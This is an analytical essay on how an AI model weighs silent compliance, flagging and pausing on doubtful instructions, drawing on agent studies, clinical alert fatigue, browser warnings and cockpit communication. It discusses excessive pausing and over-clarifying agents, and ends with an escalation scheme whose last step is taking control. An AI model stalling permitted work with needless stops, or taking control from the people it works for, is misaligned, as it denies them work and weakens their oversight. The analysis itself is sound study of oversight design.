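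- p is the chance that the instruction is mistaken.
- L is the loss if the assistant carries out a mistaken instruction.
- k is the share of that loss that a warning given alongside the result would recover, on average.
- f is the cost of reading a flag.
- c is the cost of a pause, including the interruption and the wait.

L, f and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. With silent compliance, the user loses pL on average. With flag-and-proceed, the user always spends f reading the flag and, if the instruction was mistaken, also loses whatever the warning came too late to recover. The average total is f + pL(1 − k). With a pause, the user spends c, assuming that pausing always prevents the loss from a mistaken instruction.

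Comparing the three costs in pairs gives three conditions:

- Flagging beats silence when pLk > f, so the loss it recovers on average must exceed the cost of reading it.
- Pausing beats silence when pL > c.
- Pausing beats flagging when pL(1 − k) > c − f, so the loss that a flag would fail to recover must exceed the extra cost of pausing.

Flagging is therefore best when pL lies between f/k and (c − f)/(1 − k). That range exists only if k is greater than f/c. If c is ten times f, for example, flagging is never best when it would recover less than a tenth of the loss.

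Suppose two cases both have p = 0.4, which is close to the 41% calculated earlier for suspicious instructions from ordinary users, with L = 100, f = 1 and c = 10. The first is a draft that the user can still edit, where a warning recovers 90% of the loss. The second is a payment that nobody can reverse.

| Response | Editable draft (k = 0.9) | Irreversible payment (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent compliance | 40 | 40 |
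| Flag-and-proceed | 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 | 1 + 40 = 41 |
| Pause-for-confirmation | 10 | 10 |

The assistant should write the draft and add a note, but it should ask before making the payment. With these values of p, L, f and c, proceeding with a warning and stopping to ask are equally good when k is 0.775. So the assistant should ask first unless a late warning would recover more than about three-quarters of the loss.

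For the payment, flagging comes out slightly worse than saying nothing. This seems wrong, because most people would want to know that they had probably paid the wrong account. They could then call the bank or correct the saved details before the next payment. Both are ways of recovering part of the loss, so the true value of k is rarely zero.

The decision also depends on the estimate of p. At the 7% calculated earlier for experts, the average loss from paying without asking would be 7, which is less than the 10 for a pause. If the loss from a mistake were 1,000 instead of 100, the average loss from not asking would be 70, so the assistant should ask the expert too.

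### An assistant that scheduled meetings

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a similar calculation in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment or see their calendar. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with its best guess filled in.

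The program can do nothing, ask the user or act. Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if they don't, so its expected value changes linearly with the probability that they want it. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking is also worth less than acting when the user wants the help. Doing nothing therefore has the highest expected value at low probabilities, asking at middle ones and acting at high ones. The program only has to compare its estimate of the probability with the two thresholds where the best option changes. Users could also set these thresholds themselves.

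LookOut offered help that nobody had requested, so it could safely do nothing, but an assistant that stops after receiving an instruction delays the user's work. Horvitz also didn't include proceeding with a warning as a separate option, though LookOut did something similar when its confidence was high. It created a tentative appointment, announced it, and left the user to edit and save it, so a wrong guess did little harm.

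Several of the twelve principles in the paper concern the costs in the decision rule. An interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises c. A system that is unsure should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, for instance, it displayed the whole week rather than guess.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same approach to requests in ordinary language. Its agent estimates how much an answer would improve the result, then subtracts a penalty for asking. This differs from asking whichever question would most reduce the agent's uncertainty. For example, an assistant may be uncertain why a user wants a payment made today, but if it would make the same payment whatever the reason, the answer wouldn't improve the result.

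### When nobody is there to answer

If the user is away, stopping to ask also means waiting for a reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or ask a person for it. Asking carries a fixed penalty plus the expected wait, and another search is worthwhile if its penalty is less than its chance of success multiplied by the total penalty for asking. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, but if the fixed penalty is small, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

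If the payment comes up while the user is asleep and each of the next eight hours of delay costs 5, a pause costs 50 (10 + 8 × 5), so the assistant should make the payment despite a 40% chance that it is wrong. That is right if missing the deadline is that expensive, but for most payments a night's delay costs almost nothing, so c stays close to 10. In either case, the assistant should first look for evidence, such as earlier invoices from the same supplier. If a search costs 1 and has a 30% chance of settling the question, it saves 15 on average when a pause costs 50.

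The assistant also needs a policy for questions that get no reply. LookOut waited, longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help, and then withdrew its offer. It is much riskier to treat the user's silence as consent, for example by waiting an hour and then making a payment.

When only a program reads the output, a question may make the task fail, and a flag helps only if a person eventually sees it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks an assistant to translate some Python code into JavaScript and return only valid code. In the preferred reply, the assistant assumes the code will run in Node.js, a common environment for JavaScript, and states this in a code comment instead of asking.

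A similar comment could have flagged the bug in find_minimum. Developers can also give the assistant a way to stop, like the reserved phrase that let agents in *ImpossibleBench* ask for human intervention.

### Early errors in long tasks

The rule treats L as fixed, but in a long task the loss grows as the agent builds on the mistake. Suppose p = 0.1, the delay from asking counts as a loss of 10, and each step that depends on the doubtful instruction adds 10 to L. Each dependent step then adds 1 to the expected loss from not asking, so asking is worthwhile if more than ten steps depend on the answer. The agent should ask before the first of these steps, because asking later can't save the work already done.

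Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how quickly information loses its value in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). They removed a detail from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a set point while the agent was working. The table gives results for one group of tasks, in which agents used software tools for 6 to 20 actions. Success means that at least one of three attempts worked. The recovered share is an estimate of k. It is calculated from those figures by dividing the improvement over never getting the detail by the improvement from having it at the start.

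| When the agent got the detail | Success, missing goal | Share recovered | Success, missing data source | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 100% | 0.57 | 100% |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 95% | 0.46 | 54% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 10% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 70% | 0.39 | About 0% | 0.32 | About 0% |
| 90% | 0.39 | About 0% | 0.25 | −33% |
| Never | 0.40 | 0% | 0.33 | 0% |

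An agent that misunderstood the goal could recover almost completely if it found out early, but hardly at all if it found out halfway through. Near the end, telling the agent where to find the data sometimes made results worse, perhaps because it disrupted work that might otherwise have passed. Some of these averages come from as few as five combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The details were missing rather than wrong, but an agent with a mistaken goal would probably waste its early work in the same way.

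On a set of coding tasks, agents that learned of a missing rule 90% of the way through succeeded more often than agents that never learned of it (0.68 compared with 0.56). Gulati and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

A long task may justify several pauses. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) extend Horvitz's calculation from single decisions to a sequence. When a user notices a problem, they trace the work back to the first error and correct it, and the agent redoes everything after that. The researchers use the reliability of each action and the time that checking and redoing take to calculate which checkpoints minimise the user's total time. In their worked example, the first two actions are 70% reliable and the later ones 85% to 90%, so the checks are closer together at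 first.

The researchers tested the method on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Participants finished 13.54% faster with checkpoints along the way than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the checkpoints. The researchers had built errors into the agents' work, so checkpoints would save less time with an agent that rarely went wrong.

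The agents made these errors themselves, and scheduled checks are less likely to catch a mistake in the user's instruction. If the user asked for the wrong account, a screenshot of that account will match the request, so the agent has to say why the account looks wrong.

### Pauses answered without thought

A pause doesn't prevent a loss if the user approves the mistake. If pausing prevents only a share h of the loss, it costs c + pL(1 − h). In the payment example, if the user catches half of the mistakes, pausing costs 30, which is still less than the 40 for saying nothing. Below h = 0.25, pausing is worse than saying nothing, because the user is interrupted and, when the instruction is mistaken, usually suffers the loss anyway.

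People can miss errors even when they are looking for them. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, eight participants each supervised five tasks, and they missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials. People may also start approving requests out of habit if an assistant asks too often.

The wording of the request can raise h. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends a "commitment pause" before an action that binds the user or has a large effect. The agent names the action and its key details, so that the user authorises something concrete instead of clicking through a vague "Are you sure?" For the payment, it could write: "Pay $4,800 to the account ending 2291? Your last three payments to this supplier went to a different account." The user could still approve this carelessly, but only by overlooking the fact that makes the payment suspicious.

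*Designing for Doubt* also argues that a fixed policy for each tool, rather than the model's reading of the request, should determine which actions need approval. This makes the agent predictable and protects the user when the model underestimates a risk. But people use the same email tool to send lunch plans and signed contracts, so a policy that covers the whole tool would cause many pauses that do more harm than good. For payments, requiring approval only above a set amount would avoid most of these pauses.

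### Doing the reversible part first

An assistant can often ask a question and carry on with preliminary work while it waits for the answer. OpenAI wants its models to do this when they can. For the payment, the assistant could fill in the form, check the earlier invoices and leave only the final approval until the user answers. The user then has a shorter wait after answering.

The assistant can also replace an irreversible action with one the user can undo. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to delete six months of promotional emails. The assistant offers to archive them instead, so the user can recover anything important. It also offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them. Other precautions on OpenAI's list include making a backup and doing a trial run.

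Such a change raises k. If the assistant schedules the doubtful payment for this evening and tells the user now, the warning might recover 90% of the loss, which would reduce the cost of flag-and-proceed from 41 to 5. But the user has to read the message before the evening. If that happens only half the time, k is about 0.5 and the cost rises to 21, so pausing immediately would be better.

This approach has limits. Preparatory work is wasted if the user's goal was wrong from the start. Some actions can be reversed without undoing their effects, since people may have read a calendar invitation before it is withdrawn. A substitute can also fail to do what the user wanted. Someone who wants emails deleted for privacy gets no benefit if the assistant archives them instead, so the assistant has to tell them about the change rather than silently correct the instruction.

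### How often agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on agents in ordinary use, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%), to request missing credentials or access (12%), and to get approval or confirmation before acting (11%). The list has no category for instructions that seemed mistaken, though some of the stops to get approval or offer a choice may have included a warning about a mistaken instruction.

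As users gained experience, they approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code could act without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approving every action. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%). A user who is watching can act on a warning straight away, so proceeding with a warning works better. But the median turn lasted about 45 seconds while the longest ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch for that long.

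Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so an agent that paused before every irreversible action would stop about eight times in 1,000 actions, which is far less tedious for the user than approving all of them. But the rate varies widely with the agent's job. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions, and an agent whose job is to email customers would have to stop constantly.

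Gulati and colleagues gave three models office tasks with a detail missing and let them ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50%, which would be too late for most misunderstandings about the goal. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but that label is doubtful because every task lacked a detail, although agents could complete some of the tasks anyway. All three models are now fairly old.

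### Whether a stop was warranted

Usage logs record when an agent stopped, but not whether it should have. Suppose 100 of 1,000 instructions are mistaken and an agent stops 100 times. Its stopping rate is the same whether it caught 90 of the mistakes or only 10. The mistaken instructions it missed look like ordinary completed tasks in the log.

Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which is weak evidence that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Complex tasks usually have more steps, so an agent that asked questions at random, about once every twenty steps, would show the same pattern. Claude also classified the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

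When an agent stops to ask about an instruction, the user's answer is more informative than the stop. If the user changes the instruction, the agent may have found a real mistake. But people sometimes change a correct instruction because of a confident false alarm, or approve a wrong one without reading the question. To separate these cases, researchers could run a copy of the task in an isolated environment, let the agent proceed without asking, and have experts judge whether the result would have caused harm. They would also need to review a random sample of tasks in which the agent never stopped.

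## What too many warnings do to attention

An assistant's warning prevents harm only if the user reads it. People who see dozens of warnings a day often stop reading them closely, which researchers call alert fatigue. Much of the research comes from medicine, where prescribing software checks each drug order and alerts the doctor to problems such as an allergy or a harmful combination of drugs. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

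Alert fatigue has two causes that are easy to confuse. Many warnings are wrong or irrelevant, and there are too many to read carefully. Suppose an assistant raises ten flags a day and only one is right. Reading them takes a few minutes, but the user soon learns that most flags are wrong. Another assistant raises 200 flags a day, all of them right. At 20 seconds each, they take more than an hour to read, so the user starts to skim. The first assistant needs to be more accurate, while the second needs to work out which mistakes are worth mentioning.

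### What an override rate measures

The override rate is the share of warnings that people dismiss and act against. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a 2006 review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. Override rates are still high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that clinicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

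Doctors should override irrelevant alerts, such as a warning about two drugs the patient has already taken together without trouble, so frequent overrides don't by themselves show that the alerts don't work. If 10 of 100 alerts are correct, a doctor who judges every alert perfectly will override 90, the same number as a doctor who overrides nine in ten without reading them.

| | Careful doctor | Inattentive doctor |
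|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts overridden, out of 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Irrelevant alerts overridden, out of 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 90% |
| Share of correct alerts that the doctor acted on | 100% | 10% |

The two doctors have the same override rate, and their shares of appropriate overrides are close because most of the alerts were irrelevant. Only the last row shows that one of them is ignoring dangerous errors. To calculate that row, researchers have to review the alerts that doctors accepted as well as the ones they overrode.

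Most research on whether clinicians respond appropriately to alerts covers only the alerts they override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In many of them, pharmacists or physicians compared overrides with guidelines and patients' records. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Raters within a study usually agreed closely, so the spread probably reflects differences in the alerts, the hospitals and each study's criteria.

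*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Clinicians there still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. If that share held for all clinicians, they would override about 600 of every 1,000 alerts, about 190 of them wrongly. The inappropriate overrides were serious, however, and more than a quarter of them put patients at risk of low blood pressure or a sharp fall in it.

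Alerts can also improve prescribing even when doctors dismiss most of them. An alert that changes one order in ten is valuable if that order was the dangerous one. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all reported a benefit to prescribing, though journals may be more likely to publish successes than failures.

### More reminders, fewer accepted

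Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One was overload, where clinicians get too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, where they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The data came from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013, and included nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

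Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already seen about the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

The researchers found no sign of desensitisation to six newly introduced reminders. Responses to only one, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then fell, possibly because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine.

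If each extra reminder really does cut acceptance by 30%, adding reminders eventually reduces the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of reminders when there is one per visit:

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each | Reminders accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.48 |

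The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit. A fourth reminder does more harm than good unless it is more important than the ones it draws attention away from.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that extra reminders caused the drop. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which is hard to explain by overload. Their patients may have differed in some way the data didn't capture. The researchers couldn't check a million alerts by hand, so they treated repetition as a sign that an alert was uninformative. The finding about repeats therefore doesn't separate the effect of more alerts from the effect of less useful ones.

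### A stop that doctors could hardly avoid

If doctors ignore warnings, a hospital could make them harder to ignore. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania led a randomised trial of this idea, published in 2010, at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

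The trial randomly divided 1,981 clinicians into two groups. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, when clinicians in one group ordered both drugs for a patient, a pop-up message stated that the system could not process the order. They could get past it only by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection, or by phoning the pharmacist. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop". A hard stop blocks the order completely, while a soft stop only warns. In the control group, pharmacists phoned the prescriber about the combination, as they normally did.

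The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

Strom planned to run the trial for seven months, but it ended after six because the stop delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

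The hospital's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it was so confident in the stop that it thought withholding it from the control group would be unethical. The board allowed the trial on the condition that the researchers monitor patients for harm, which is how they found the delays.

The stop clearly changed what clinicians did, but the 57.2% doesn't show how often they were right to drop an order. At the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the stop led them to drop about 85 more, with one known delay for every 21 of these. Whether that was worth it depends on how many cases of bleeding the stop prevented, which a count of reordered drugs doesn't measure. The trial also compared the stop with phone calls, so it doesn't show how much better a stop works than an ordinary pop-up.

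The design had an avoidable weakness because it included only one legitimate reason for prescribing both drugs, and a clinician with any other reason had to make a phone call. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

### What changed when browsers changed their warnings

Web browsers also warn people about dangers, but on a far larger scale. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often people clicked through to the site anyway.

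| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (sites that trick people into giving away information) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A browser shows a certificate warning when it can't confirm that a site is what it claims to be. The cause may be an attack, but it is often a badly configured server. Warnings about malicious software and phishing were nearly always correct. In both browsers, people ignored certificate warnings more often than those warnings, possibly because they had learned which ones tend to be false alarms. In Chrome, they also clicked through the most common certificate error faster and more often than other certificate errors.

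Part of the 37-point gap between Firefox's and Chrome's click-through rates for certificate warnings may come from how often each browser repeated a warning. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, but Chrome showed a warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through from two warnings (50%) and Chrome nine from ten (90%) for the same behavior.

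In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested the effect of design by showing a random sample of Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. These users clicked through 56.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. The researchers estimate that design explains between a third and half of the gap in click-through rates between the browsers. The upper figure assumes that Firefox's extra confirmation box would have had the same effect in Chrome.

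Some obvious ideas made little difference. The copied warning required two clicks to continue, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. A picture of a policeman didn't help either. The researchers suspect the improvement came from the text, layout or choice of default button, but they didn't test these separately.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

The closest evidence on AI assistants comes from coding agents that ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, but only 61% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work.

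Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve without thinking, but that figure has the same weakness as an override rate. Most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. A plan contains many more choices that a user might want to change, so people would reject plans more often than commands, even if they read both with equal care.

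An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because it measured whether people caught dangerous commands. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share of dangerous commands that people caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

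That drop is consistent with alert fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. But fatigue during the session can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have arrived with the habit of approving everything, or not understood what the command would do. They may also have been less careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects.

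Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the experiment.

These requests also differ from error flags. Claude Code asks for permission because of the kind of action it is about to take, whether or not anything seems wrong, while a flag points to a problem. A tester who saw "this command deletes the customer database, which you asked me to keep" would probably have caught the danger more often than one who saw only the command. The experiment is therefore better evidence about routine confirmations than about flags, though flags would become routine too if an assistant raised one for every small doubt.

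### Designing warnings for a conversation

An assistant can give fewer warnings by ranking the problems it finds. Suppose a user asks it to polish a grant application, and it finds a budget above the funder's limit, two inconsistent date formats and a clumsy heading. The budget could disqualify the application, so the assistant should mention it first. It can list the other problems in one line at the end, or leave them out if they don't matter to the funder.

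Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, concluded that switching off drug interaction alerts across a whole hospital was problematic, because physicians differ in what they know and departments differ in how they monitor patients. An AI assistant can decide case by case, so it could leave out a basic warning for a user who has just explained the danger correctly and still give it to a beginner.

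Learning which flags each user dismisses would be a risky way to do this. The inattentive doctor in the earlier example dismissed nine correct alerts, and software that learned from those choices would hide the warnings the doctor most needed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, lists this kind of learning and ranking alerts by severity among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue. Both have proved feasible only in single-site studies.

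The case for suppressing repeated warnings is stronger. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode 99.9% of its later repeats for the same patient. The repeats took up attention and changed almost nothing. An assistant should therefore remember that a user has dismissed a warning, at least for the rest of the task.

An assistant shouldn't treat a dismissed warning as dismissed forever. In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt studied how long browsers should remember a user's decision to ignore a certificate warning. Repeated false alarms make a browser seem less trustworthy, but some people change their minds about ignoring a warning. Browsers have to rely largely on a time limit, while an assistant can also consider what has changed since the dismissal. If a user dismisses a warning about a doubtful price in a private draft and then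 asks to send the quotation to 200 customers, the assistant has a good reason to mention the price again.

The reason for a warning should be in the warning itself. Chrome's certificate warning had a "Help me understand" button, and people clicked it 1.6% of the time. Chrome also named the specific error in its main text, and click-through rates varied with the error. Firefox showed the error only in a later dialog, where it had little effect on what people did. For the grant application, "the budget is $12,000 over the limit, so the funder may reject it" gives the user the problem and the consequence. The best wording also depends on how people react to being corrected.

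An assistant should reserve stops for grave cases, partly because pausing causes delay and partly because frequent stops become routine. It has an advantage over the pop-up in Strom's trial, which accepted only one reason for going ahead. A doctor could tell an assistant in a sentence why a patient needs both drugs, and the assistant could assess a reason that its designers never thought of. But a stop is easier to get past if any sentence will do, and if the assistant accepts "yes, go ahead" without a reason, the stop is no more than an ordinary warning.

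A warning in a chat is easy to miss because it looks like the text around it. A browser warning fills the page, but an assistant's warning may be one sentence in the sixth paragraph of a reply. If every reply ends with a reminder to check important details, users will learn to skip the last paragraph and will miss a real warning there. Assistants should put serious warnings at the top of the reply, on their own line, and leave out routine reminders.

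The timing of a warning also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. An assistant that notices the budget problem while the user is fixing a heading could wait until the heading is done, as long as it warns the user before they submit the application.

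## How strongly to warn: lessons from aviation and medicine

A user who reads a mildly worded warning may not realise how serious the problem is. Airlines and hospitals have dealt with this for decades. In both, junior staff often notice errors by senior colleagues who have the final say. An AI assistant is in a similar position when it warns its principal and then defers.

### The takeoff of Air Florida Flight 90

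On 13 January 1982, a Boeing 737 waited in heavy snow at Washington National Airport. A ground crew finished removing snow and ice from it at 3:10 p.m., but the pilots didn't get permission to take off until 3:59. Their conversation appears in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982).

Both pilots could see snow on the wings. When the captain said he had a little on his side, the first officer replied that his had a quarter to half an inch "all the way". The first officer later called de-icing a "losing battle" that gave "a false feeling of security". Fischer, in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, also quotes his suggestion to "check those tops again", to which the captain answered that they would get to go in a minute.

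The crew had left the engines' anti-ice system off. Ice blocked the pressure probes, so the gauges showed takeoff power while the engines produced much less. The first officer was flying, but only the captain could decide to abandon the takeoff. As the plane gathered speed, the first officer said, "that don't seem right, does it?" and then, "that's not right". The captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty", meaning 80 knots. "Naw, I don't think that's right," said the first officer. About nine seconds later he said "maybe it is", and then, "I don't know". The plane barely climbed, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. The crash killed 74 of the 79 people on board and four people on the bridge.

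Fischer and her colleague Judith Orasanu, of NASA, argue that the first officer only hinted at a problem. He never stated what he suspected or what he wanted the captain to do. The NTSB concluded that the first officer had expressed his doubt clearly, and that the captain's failure to respond and reject the takeoff was a direct cause of the crash. It calculated that the plane could have stopped safely even from 120 knots.

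Both views are partly right. "That's not right" is a flat contradiction, so the first officer was hardly too polite at that moment. But he didn't say what "that" was. The FAA's *Air Florida Flight 90, N62AF* lists three things he may have meant: the slow acceleration, the quiet engines, or the position of the power levers. If he had said that the levers were too far back for the power reading, the captain could have checked. The NTSB replies that a captain doesn't need an explanation, because an observation that something is wrong is reason enough to stop.

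The first officer had also played down the danger. While they waited, he said that the outer wings would shed their snow during takeoff, and he attributed a difference between the engine readings to exhaust from the plane ahead. He probably didn't know how much danger they were in, so politeness alone can't explain his weak warnings.

### Six grades from hint to command

Linguists use the term mitigated speech for indirect or deferential wording that softens what the speaker means. Fischer and Orasanu sorted pilots' requests into six grades, using examples that all concern a storm ahead.

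| Grade, from most to least direct | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Subordinates have a good reason to hint, because correcting a captain can seem like a challenge to the captain's skill or authority. A hint only points out the problem and lets the captain decide what to do. But the captain may not realize that the hint is a request, or may mistake the subordinate's politeness for indecision.

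In one study, 157 US pilots read eight scenarios in which the other pilot had made an error, and wrote down exactly what they would say. Captains mostly gave commands, while first officers mostly hinted. In riskier scenarios, the share of first officers' requests that were commands, obligation statements or suggestions rose from 24% to 47%, but hints were still the most common choice. First officers hinted more when the risk was high and the captain's error was also embarrassing, so they were least direct in some of the cases where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

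This pattern isn't universal. Among 376 pilots from three European countries, captains and first officers differed less, and commands became the most common choice for one group of first officers when the risk was high. A smaller study of women pilots found that rank affected directness but gender did not.

In another experiment, 63 pilots imagined that they had made the errors themselves and rated how well each phrasing would get them to act. They rated commands below obligation statements, even when the risk was high. They also rated requests higher when they came with a reason, though the reason didn't make the requests seem more or less direct. An assistant can therefore make a warning more persuasive by explaining it, without making it sound like an order.

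These are opinions about what would work, and the scale favoured tact because the researchers defined the top score as appropriate to the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate". A rude remark that worked would have scored badly. Captains also rated hints highly, but many of the first officers' hints were as specific as "Clearance was to 9000!" A 1988 study by the linguist Charlotte Linde, which Fischer cites, examined crews' conversations and found that captains were less likely to act on indirect suggestions from first officers than on direct ones.

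"Clearance was to 9000!" and "That return at 25 miles looks mean" are both hints on this scale, but only the first gives the captain a fact to check. It matters how specific a warning is, as well as how forceful. An assistant can respect the user's authority and still state exactly what is wrong.

### Errors that nobody challenged

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part, including the Air Florida crash. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge another crew member's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 cases, the unchallenged error was one that the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident.

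First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job. The errors that went unchallenged were often poor decisions by the captain, especially decisions not to act, such as continuing a bad approach instead of climbing away to try again. The NTSB suggests that decisions not to act are hard to challenge because there is no obvious moment to speak, and a first officer may keep hoping that the captain is about to act. An assistant faces a similar problem when a user's plan gets slowly worse over a long task.

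The NTSB couldn't tell how many of these errors the other crew member had noticed without saying anything. Training people to speak up won't help with errors they haven't noticed.

More recent research suggests that complete silence is rare. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, studied cockpit recordings and concluded that speaking up to those in power is not enough. According to Psych Safety's summary, which has the same title, someone voiced a concern in all but two of 172 accidents, but the accidents differed in how others responded.

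This is compatible with the earlier study, because a crew can voice one concern and miss another. The Air Florida first officer questioned the instruments, but in its account of the flight the NTSB mentions no objection when the captain answered "off" to the anti-ice checklist item. Both studies also covered only flights that ended in accidents, so they left out any warning that prevented one and can't show how often warnings succeed.

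### Three schemes for escalating a warning

Crews and hospital staff learn set ways to make a warning stronger when a milder one fails. One scheme has four steps, known as probe, alert, challenge and emergency:

1. Probe: ask a question to check whether the other person has seen the problem.
2. Alert: state the problem and what it could lead to.
3. Challenge: say plainly that the current course should stop.
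4. Emergency: take control to prevent the harm.

A shorter scheme, common in hospitals, uses three phrases in order: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". Staff learn to treat the third as a signal to stop and talk.

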